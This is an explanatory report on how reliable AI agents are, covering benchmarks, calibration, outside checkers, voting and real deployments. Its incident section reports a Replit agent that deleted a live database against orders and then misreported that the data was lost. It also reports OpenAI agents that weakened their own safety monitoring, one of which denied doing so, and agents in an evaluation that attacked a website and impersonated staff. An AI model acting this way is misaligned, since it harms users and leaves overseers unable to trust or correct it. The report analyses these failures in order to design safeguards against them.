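| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one attempt but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. If their errors had been independent, they would have averaged about 60% on that measure, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions.

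GPT-6.2 Astra is very close to the steady agent, because its score hardly falls when it answers the same question four times. Nearly all of its errors come from questions it gets wrong every time, so asking again and comparing the answers would catch few of them.

A model's mistakes are still hard to avoid, because the questions it fails don't share an obvious feature. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four near-copies, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly all six times. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. A hospital could send every case involving shared equipment to a person, but it can't pick out the risky cases this way when failures depend on which version of a picture the agent sees.

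Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). In another 8%, they answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the detail that had changed. A language model assigned these causes, but a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues found that raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high helped far more on text tasks than on vision tasks. Its score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

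These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because every question was one that at least one model had already got wrong during development. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, a lower score than the best models achieved, and nobody tested whether people could get all 16 right.

### Confidence that a person can act on

When a task is over, Rabanser and colleagues show the model its whole run and ask how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. Calibration compares these ratings with the results. The team sorts the runs into groups by confidence and calculates

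$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of runs in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{y}_b$ is the group's success rate and $\bar{c}_b$ is its average confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0.

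Suppose three agents each produce 100 operating schedules, of which 80 are right. A coordinator has time to check 20 and starts with the lowest-rated ones.

| | Same rating for all | Informative ratings | Overconfident ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80% for all 100 | 95% for 80, 20% for 20 | 99% for 80, 90% for 20 |
| Schedules that are right | 80 of 100 | 76 of 80, 4 of 20 | 76 of 80, 4 of 20 |
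| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Bad schedules caught | about 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The agent that gives every schedule the same rating is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the coordinator choose which schedules to check. Discrimination measures whether an agent can tell which cases are doubtful, and sending doubtful cases to a person works only if it can. Calibration matters when the hospital sets a fixed limit. If the hospital checked only schedules rated below 85%, it would check none of the overconfident agent's schedules.

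Calibration has clearly improved in newer models, and Claude models generally do best. Discrimination has improved less consistently. It has risen in recent models on τ-bench, but for most of them, selecting high-confidence runs was still no better than selecting runs at random. GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 on that benchmark is based on a small number of failures. On GAIA, discrimination has barely improved overall, and it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

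On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's ratings earned a Brier score of 0.844, only slightly better than the 0.837 it would have earned by rating every run at 79.5%, its average success rate. This was still an improvement on GPT-5.2, whose ratings were worse than a constant guess. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for a constant guess.

All these ratings come after the agent has finished. By then, an agent working alone may already have refunded the wrong ticket, so a developer who wants to prevent such errors has to ask for the rating before the agent takes the action.

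### Objections and replies

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 of the tasks concern a single simulated airline. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they ran each benchmark with only one harness and that another might give different results. They plan to add widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, adds that neither benchmark covers medicine, law or finance, where failures have more serious consequences.

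The same reviewer objects to the equal weights in the overall score, and the weights do affect the result. GPT-5.5's overall score on GAIA was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2, but almost all of that gain came from robustness, mainly because tool faults no longer reduced its accuracy. A hospital that needs to know which schedules to check would care more about discrimination, which got worse. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users should choose their own weights and look at the separate metrics. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked them to show slow progress.

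The reviewer also doubts that a model's own rating measures its confidence well. Rabanser and colleagues answer that ordinary customers of the leading companies can't see a model's internal probabilities, so asking the model is the practical option. This is a fair reason to use the ratings when measuring what customers get today, but a separately trained judge might predict failures better.

Rabanser and colleagues accept a more basic objection, that reliability will follow once models are capable enough, but only for a model that never fails. They say current models are far from that point. For agents that act alone where the stakes are high, they think reliability would stop being a separate concern at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

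The results from Kelly and colleagues partly support this objection. GPT-6.2 Astra repeats its answers almost perfectly on easy questions, so greater capability may well bring consistency on tasks that are easy for a model. But Astra would still need to cut its errors on those questions by a factor of about 22 to reach 99.9%.

Rabanser and colleagues expect perfect reliability to take longer than the roughly three years that a straight line through their early results would suggest. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The newest models they tested date from the spring of 2026, and nobody has yet published the same twelve metrics for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

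## How outside checks make unreliable planners more dependable

A model that often makes mistakes can still give dependable results if an outside check catches its errors before anyone acts on them. Suppose an agent's operating schedules are right 80% of the time, and a checker passes every right schedule but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 1.2% of the schedules that pass are then wrong. If a weaker agent is right only 10% of the time, 31% of the schedules that pass the same checker are wrong. A sound checker passes only valid schedules, so those that pass are equally trustworthy whichever agent wrote them, though the weaker agent needs more attempts to produce one.

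### Propose, check and try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned this idea into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and programs called critics check it. Hard critics test strict requirements such as legal actions, timing and budgets, while soft critics assess qualities such as style. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller sends the model feedback, which can range from a bare "try again" to a list of every error, and the model makes another attempt.

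Any plan that leaves this loop satisfies all the hard critics, but the loop may never produce one, because the model still has to come up with a valid plan. With the validator VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, up from about a third on the first attempt. On the disguised version, it solved only about 10%. If each round had offered a fresh one-in-three chance, GPT-4 would have solved 99.8% of the ordinary problems within 15 rounds, so the failures must have been concentrated on problems it couldn't solve even after VAL pointed out its errors.

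The paper's title is outdated, since the best models now roughly match planning programs on formal tasks. But they still fail on some of those tasks, and a validator would stop their invalid plans from reaching the user.

The critic has to be independent of the model's own judgement. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, where connected points must have different colours. Its results got worse because it rejected some correct colourings and then settled on wrong ones.

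Many real goals have no hard critic. A program can check that no two operations use the robotic scope at once, but not that the patient moved to Thursday could safely wait. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), also by Kambhampati, points out that the lack of a sound checker makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic. In practice, the hospital should have programs check equipment, rooms and shifts, and treat the choice of which patient to move as unchecked, even if another model confidently approves it.

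### Letting a planning program do the search

In another design, the language model only translates an ordinary description of the task into PDDL, and a classical planning program finds the plan. Because the planner is sound, its plan always follows the rules in the PDDL files. But here the language model writes those rules, and the planner can't check whether they are true.

In the delivery problem with a truck in Paris and a parcel in Lyon, suppose the model omits the rule that the truck must be in the same city as a parcel to load it. The planner may then return a three-step plan: load the parcel, drive from Paris to Lille, and unload the parcel. VAL will accept this plan if it checks the plan against the same faulty rules. A planner that looks for short plans will tend to exploit a missing rule, because breaking the rule saves steps.

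In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues measured how often models get the rules right. They wrote 24 new planning domains, so that models couldn't recall them from training, and asked nine models to write the actions from English descriptions. Most of the files ran. To test whether they were also correct, the researchers took 16 of the domains, generated up to 100 plans for each of two problems, and checked whether every plan from the model's version was valid in the true version and vice versa. GPT-5-mini did best, passing in 5 of the 16 domains.

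The test is strict, since one bad plan among hundreds means failing a domain. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The kind of error is more worrying than the score, because the most common discrepancy on the eight hardest domains was that the model's rules allowed plans that the true rules forbid. In a hospital, a missing rule can lead to the scope being double-booked, whereas a rule that is too strict may leave a usable slot empty.

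*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, compared three translation methods on about 100 domains. After up to three rounds of corrections from a syntax checker, 87% to 93% of the files ran. But the average F1 score for preconditions was only 57 to 64 out of 100, compared with 61 to 70 for effects. Preconditions are probably harder to write because, as the researchers suggest, ordinary descriptions state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit.

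Models are also poor at checking such rules for errors. In *ALPSBench*, they flagged 29% of correct actions as faulty and missed 12% of the faulty ones. They correctly named a fact that was missing from an action 44.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a fact that didn't belong there. A second model checking the rules is therefore weakest at finding the omissions that do the most damage.

### Repairing a plan against a map of the world

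A checker that can identify why a plan fails can sometimes repair it too. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. It keeps a graph of rooms, objects and relations, such as "the cup is inside the cupboard" and "the cupboard is closed". It also stores the preconditions and effects of nine basic actions.

GAVEL runs the language model's plan on this graph before the robot moves. If the plan includes grasping a cup that is out of reach, GAVEL inserts a step to walk to it. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, GAVEL inserts a step to open the door and makes sure the robot closes it afterwards. It requests a new plan from the language model only when the graph doesn't determine the correction, and it limits the number of requests.

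The team tested each part separately on 100 chores that took about 12 actions on average.

| Method | Qwen3-4B success | Model calls | Qwen3-8B success | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.8% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Graph reports errors, model rewrites plan | 55.4% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Graph repairs plan, no rewriting | 67.7% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
| GAVEL (repairs first, then rewriting if needed) | 88.8% | 1.7 | 91.8% | 1.5 |

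With the graph, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 19.9% to 92.6% on 500 longer instructions that each combined two to five chores. Stronger models also improved on a subset of 100 of these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6% to 99.4%. The much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 75.2% with the graph, far better than either of these models without it.

The language model was still necessary. A planner that used only the differences between the current graph and the desired one completed 60.2% of the 500 instructions. It failed on exactly those that needed an appliance, because it couldn't infer from the difference between a dirty plate and a clean one that the robot should run the dishwasher.

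GAVEL's guarantee also depends on its input. In 21 of the 38 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the system had misidentified the objects in the instruction, so it was checking a plan for the wrong task. The graph used the same nine actions as the simulator, so the experiment provides little evidence about how GAVEL would perform with missing rules. It also ignored whether the robot's arm could reach an object without hitting something. A hospital would have to build and maintain its own graph, and the 99% results are best read as what GAVEL could achieve with a nearly perfect one.

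### A million steps by vote

All these designs need a formal description of the task. MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab, relies instead on agreement between repeated answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER makes each move a separate job. A fresh model call receives the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the new positions. The system repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning positions to the next job. No call has to read a long history, so earlier steps can't distract it. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

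$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p$ is 99.9%, the chance of completing the puzzle with one vote per move is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead divides the chance of a wrong move by about a thousand, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four. The team used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and got every move right.

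The formula assumes that a wrong answer on one call doesn't make the same wrong answer more likely on the next. This was nearly true, but one move needed 18 rounds of votes for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was unusually long or badly formatted, since these often came from a confused line of reasoning. When they repaired badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance.

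If a model is usually wrong about a step, voting makes a wrong result more likely. When the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, that answer wins 23% of the time if the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it must lead by ten. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies MAKER's voting as statistical redundancy rather than a deterministic check.

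The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step was equally simple, and the positions of the disks contained all the information the next call needed. They acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test execution rather than planning. They leave open how to divide up tasks whose steps aren't known in advance. An operating department's schedule would be much harder to divide, since moving one patient changes which moves are sensible for all the others.

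### When voters share their mistakes

Votes among different agents face the same problem of shared errors. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.7\%$$

Now suppose all three agents are wrong on the same 2% of cases. For each agent's total error rate to stay at 5%, it must err independently on about 3.1% of the other cases. The majority is then wrong on all of those shared cases and about 0.3% of the rest, or 2.3% overall.

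| Number of agents | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 2% of cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.03% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.00% |

Adding more agents lowers the error rate to 2% but no further. A test of a few dozen cases could easily fail to show the difference between the two columns.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, and that a few kinds of fault, mostly in particular geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology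 for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the result to shared readings of ambiguous specifications and similar ways of reasoning. Later work by Les Hatton showed that several versions can still be more reliable than one, as they are in the table.

Language models have even more in common than those programmers did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

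In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same problem. All 67 models tested failed the same 17 competition mathematics problems, 5.2% of the set, so no system that selects one of their answers, by vote or otherwise, could have scored above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2.3%, so testing models two at a time underestimates how often they all fail together. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a few faulty answer keys would also make every model look wrong.

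Panels of models that judge other models' work have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8\bar\phi} = 2.2$$

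The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. When all nine members agreed, they were right in only 90.9% of cases, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people about often ambiguous sentences, so some of the models' errors are arguable. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes.

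A second checker adds most when it has different information or works in a different way. Three models that read the same out-of-date database will all report that a scope is available, but a scanner on the equipment cupboard can show that it is gone.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification of software comes closest to the ideal of a sound check. A programmer states a property that a program should have and writes a proof of it, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models suit this work well because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

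In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with the company Theorem that formally verified 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs had previously taken experts years to write, which made them impractical for most software.

The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried were harmless. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 of these programs, once compiled, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

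This result is much stronger than a high test score and doesn't depend on how reliable Claude is, but it is narrow. A library could read a patient's weight as 7 kg instead of 70, exit normally, and still satisfy the proof. The proofs leave out larger inputs and any function that the 239 test programs don't reach. They also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they don't directly cover code compiled for another kind of chip or hardware that departs from the model.

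Verification works here because "never crashes" has an exact meaning that applies to every library. Someone would have to define "gives each patient a safe slot" before proving that a system does it, and the proof would be only as good as that definition, just as a plan is only as good as its PDDL file.

### Human approval

When no program can check the result, organisations usually ask a person to approve it. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the person catches. If an agent gets 5% of schedules wrong and a coordinator catches 60% of the bad ones, 2% of all schedules are still wrong when they reach the wards. The 60% is an illustration, because few studies have directly measured how well people catch errors in long agent runs.

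The closest evidence on how well people catch an agent's mistakes comes from people who looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. They had the full record of each run, but they sometimes disagreed about where it went wrong, and in many failed runs they found no single wrong step. A coordinator with a minute to approve a finished schedule will probably miss more, especially if the agent has attached a confident summary.

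More reliable agents could make human review harder. If a hospital makes twenty schedule changes a week and the agent gets one in a thousand wrong, a coordinator will see about one bad schedule a year. It is hard to keep checking closely after hundreds of good schedules, and the hospital can't judge from one case a year whether its coordinators would notice a bad one.

Kambhampati and colleagues have programs, rather than people, check each plan in the cycle of proposals and corrections. Having people check every draft would take too much of their time, and it could also hide how much they contribute. A user who keeps saying "try again" until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer, as happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. In this design, experts help write and approve the rules once for each kind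 of task, and users settle the goal once for each problem.

Checking the rules is a better use of a coordinator's attention than checking each schedule, because one correction to the rules protects every later schedule. But reviewers would have to look for missing rules, which is harder than spotting a wrong one. Kambhampati also points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that approval is of little value if the approver can't work out the answer. A hospital could test its reviewers by adding known bad schedules to the approval queue, blocking those schedules from reaching the wards, and counting how many the coordinators reject.

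## What has happened when agents did real work

Real work exposes agents to conditions that test designers tend to leave out, such as customers who lie and instructions that weren't written for a machine. But reports of such work are poor evidence of how often agents fail, because nobody publishes the number of runs that went well. When an agent deletes a company's database, readers can't tell whether this happens in one run in a hundred or one in a million. *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an agent that recommended firing an employee for repeated lateness, but an agent that drew up sensible rotas for a year would probably not have made the news.

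Reports of failures can also arrive late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A single incident can still prove that a kind of failure happens, and it often shows which safeguard was missing. But to estimate how often agents succeed, someone has to test them on real jobs and count every result.

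### Real jobs, graded like a person's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave such tasks to six models in November. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

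An October round with slightly older models shows more clearly how models fall short. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It made one attempt at each task, with no human help.

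Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. At 65%, a person still has to find and fix every fault, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work or sent it back had it come from an employee.

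The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra mistook the missing answers for evidence of what those models could do and presented them as a key finding. The setting was easy to correct, but a reader could have discovered the error only by checking how Astra had set up the experiment.

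The test has 11 tasks from one employer and gives models one attempt at each, so it can't measure how consistent they are. Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do. It dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This keeps the test useful but makes the employee standard harder to reach, because only the harder tasks remain. In February, a researcher tried to hand over tasks from his own job to agents for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and they failed all of them.

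### Freelance projects that clients would accept

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, 3D design, animation, audio and data analysis. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

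When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models from mid-2026. It also compares human grading with an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version.

| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Projects out of 240 | Automation rate, automated judge |
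|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 8 each | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | – |

Only part of this large increase came from better models. The three newer models also ran in better harnesses, which gave them up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center for AI Safety found this criticism especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

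In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted it, and so might an automated judge that can't operate 3D software well enough to inspect the model.

The researchers had tuned the judge so that its acceptance rate on the four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. But it accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer compare two agents. A company that used it to approve finished work would accept many faulty projects, and would not have discovered the problem by testing the judge on last year's agents.

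The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, whereas METR found a clear fall on software tasks. The exact slope is uncertain because each model had only 15 to 38 successes, but the Center for AI Safety gives plausible reasons why success rates didn't fall. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly but the agents still can't do it, while they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

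### An agent that ran a shop

The agents in these tests finished a job and stopped, whereas in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which created the simulated vending business, to see how an agent would run a real one. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claudius kept notes on its cash and stock because the full history was too long for its context window.

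Claudius lost money, partly because it didn't keep track of what things cost. It sold tungsten cubes, a novelty that employees had asked for, for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this made little sense and announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

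Claudius also invented facts and acted on them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing a record of a meeting with security that never took place, in which someone supposedly told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. It had replaced one false record with another without checking either. Anthropic couldn't fully explain why the episode began or ended.

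For a second phase later that year, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It added customer-management software and stock records that included the price paid for each item. It also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

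Anthropic introduced better models and better structure together and kept adjusting the system throughout, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The new stock records directly addressed the error with the tungsten cubes, and Anthropic considered the procedures one of its most effective changes. It had less success with a second agent that acted as chief executive, which was supposed to impose discipline but approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, legal problems and manipulation by customers remained obstacles. In one case, the agents were ready to fix a price for a future delivery of onions until an employee warned them. US law has banned that kind of contract since 1958.

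Claudius also continued to accept people's claims too readily. Late in 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, using a forged document to convince it that the company's board had approved this. Such an agent needs a way to verify who may change its instructions, because a convincing document is easy to produce.

### Three incidents, decision by decision

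Serious incidents usually combine several faults. An agent makes a planning error when it chooses a bad action given what it believes. It makes a world-model error when it is wrong about the state of its environment or about what an action will do. A missing safeguard is a protection outside the agent that would have prevented the harm regardless of what the agent believed.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Most of the account of how this happened comes from the agent's messages, which Lemkin posted on X.

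| Step | What happened | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lemkin told the agent to change nothing without permission | Missing safeguard: the agent could still change everything |
| 2 | Queries returned no data, and the agent concluded that the database was empty | World-model error |
| 3 | It ran a command that altered the database, without asking | Planning error: Lemkin had forbidden changes, whatever the database contained |
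| 4 | The command erased live records | Missing safeguard: the agent was working directly on the live database |
| 5 | The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data | World-model error: Lemkin restored it |

The cause of the third step is unknown. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what went on inside it, because a language model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text. The false statement in the last step could have done as much damage as the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up data he could still recover.

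Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones, and worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. A separate database would have prevented the loss even if the agent had made the same mistakes. The agent didn't need to touch live data to do its job, just as none of the unsafe actions in the benchmark runs was necessary for the task.

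OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* covers two cases that the company described a few days later. In both, an agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and weakened it. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

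If the agents believed that the instruction covered the monitoring, they made a world-model error, because an agent's permissions are part of the state it has to model. If they knew that it didn't and went ahead because the monitoring was in the way of the task, they made the wrong choice despite having correct beliefs. The false denial is also ambiguous, since an agent could have lost track of its own action or concealed it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been persisting too hard at their tasks, without bad intent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Agents should not be able to change the system that monitors them, however they interpret their instructions, and that safeguard was missing.

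In the third case, agents' actions during a test reached the real world. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026 in which agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website and impersonated staff. The agents were taking part in an outside evaluation of how well AI systems behave, which involved the company Trajectory Labs, and they accessed no private data.

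An agent might try to attack a live website because it mistakes the site for part of the test, which would be a world-model error. It might also know that the site is real and attack it anyway. The attempts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly suspected that its simulated vending business was a test, and the only harm was a poor score. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test could do far more harm. Whatever the agent believes, evaluators can protect outsiders by blocking access to every system that isn't part of the test.

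### Rewriting very large programs

Agents have also completed some very large jobs. With one engineer supervising, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* in July 2026.

GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex), one engineer drove most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

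Bun's agents translated nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read closely. The engineer must have relied heavily on automatic checks, and rewrites are unusually easy to check this way. The old program defines what the new one should do, so developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. They can also reuse any test that checks what the program does rather than how its code is written. Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs. If an agent misunderstands a function, a failed test can reveal the mistake within minutes, while customers keep using the old version.

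These conditions help explain how Claude models could rewrite half a million lines in the same year that Fable 5 fell short on 84% of freelance projects. A client who commissions an animation has no finished version to compare with the agent's, and a hospital has no correct copy of tomorrow's operating schedule. Even in a rewrite, automatic checks miss any behaviour that nobody thought to test.

Both success stories come from companies with an interest in them, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. Nobody has counted the similar projects that other companies abandoned. Still, the two rewrites show that agents can complete months or years of human work when the task comes with a way to check the results.

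### Prescribing from a short list

Utah is trying another way to make agents usable, by restricting what they can do. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but Nolla's system has to choose the initial treatment rather than continue one that someone has already chosen.

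A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews each decision afterwards, when the patient may already have started treatment. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

The early reviews can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, reviewers would have a 90% chance of finding none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance among the first 500. The short list has to limit the harm from the mistakes they miss. For example, the system can't prescribe isotretinoin capsules, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects, even if it fails to identify a pregnancy.

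The list offers less protection against a wrong diagnosis. If the system mistakes another skin disease for acne, every drug on the list may be wrong, and the patient may lose time before getting the right treatment. A physician who later checked one prescription in 20 would see only about 5% of such mistakes, so most would be discovered only if the patient returned or complained.

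## What critical applications require and how it could be shown

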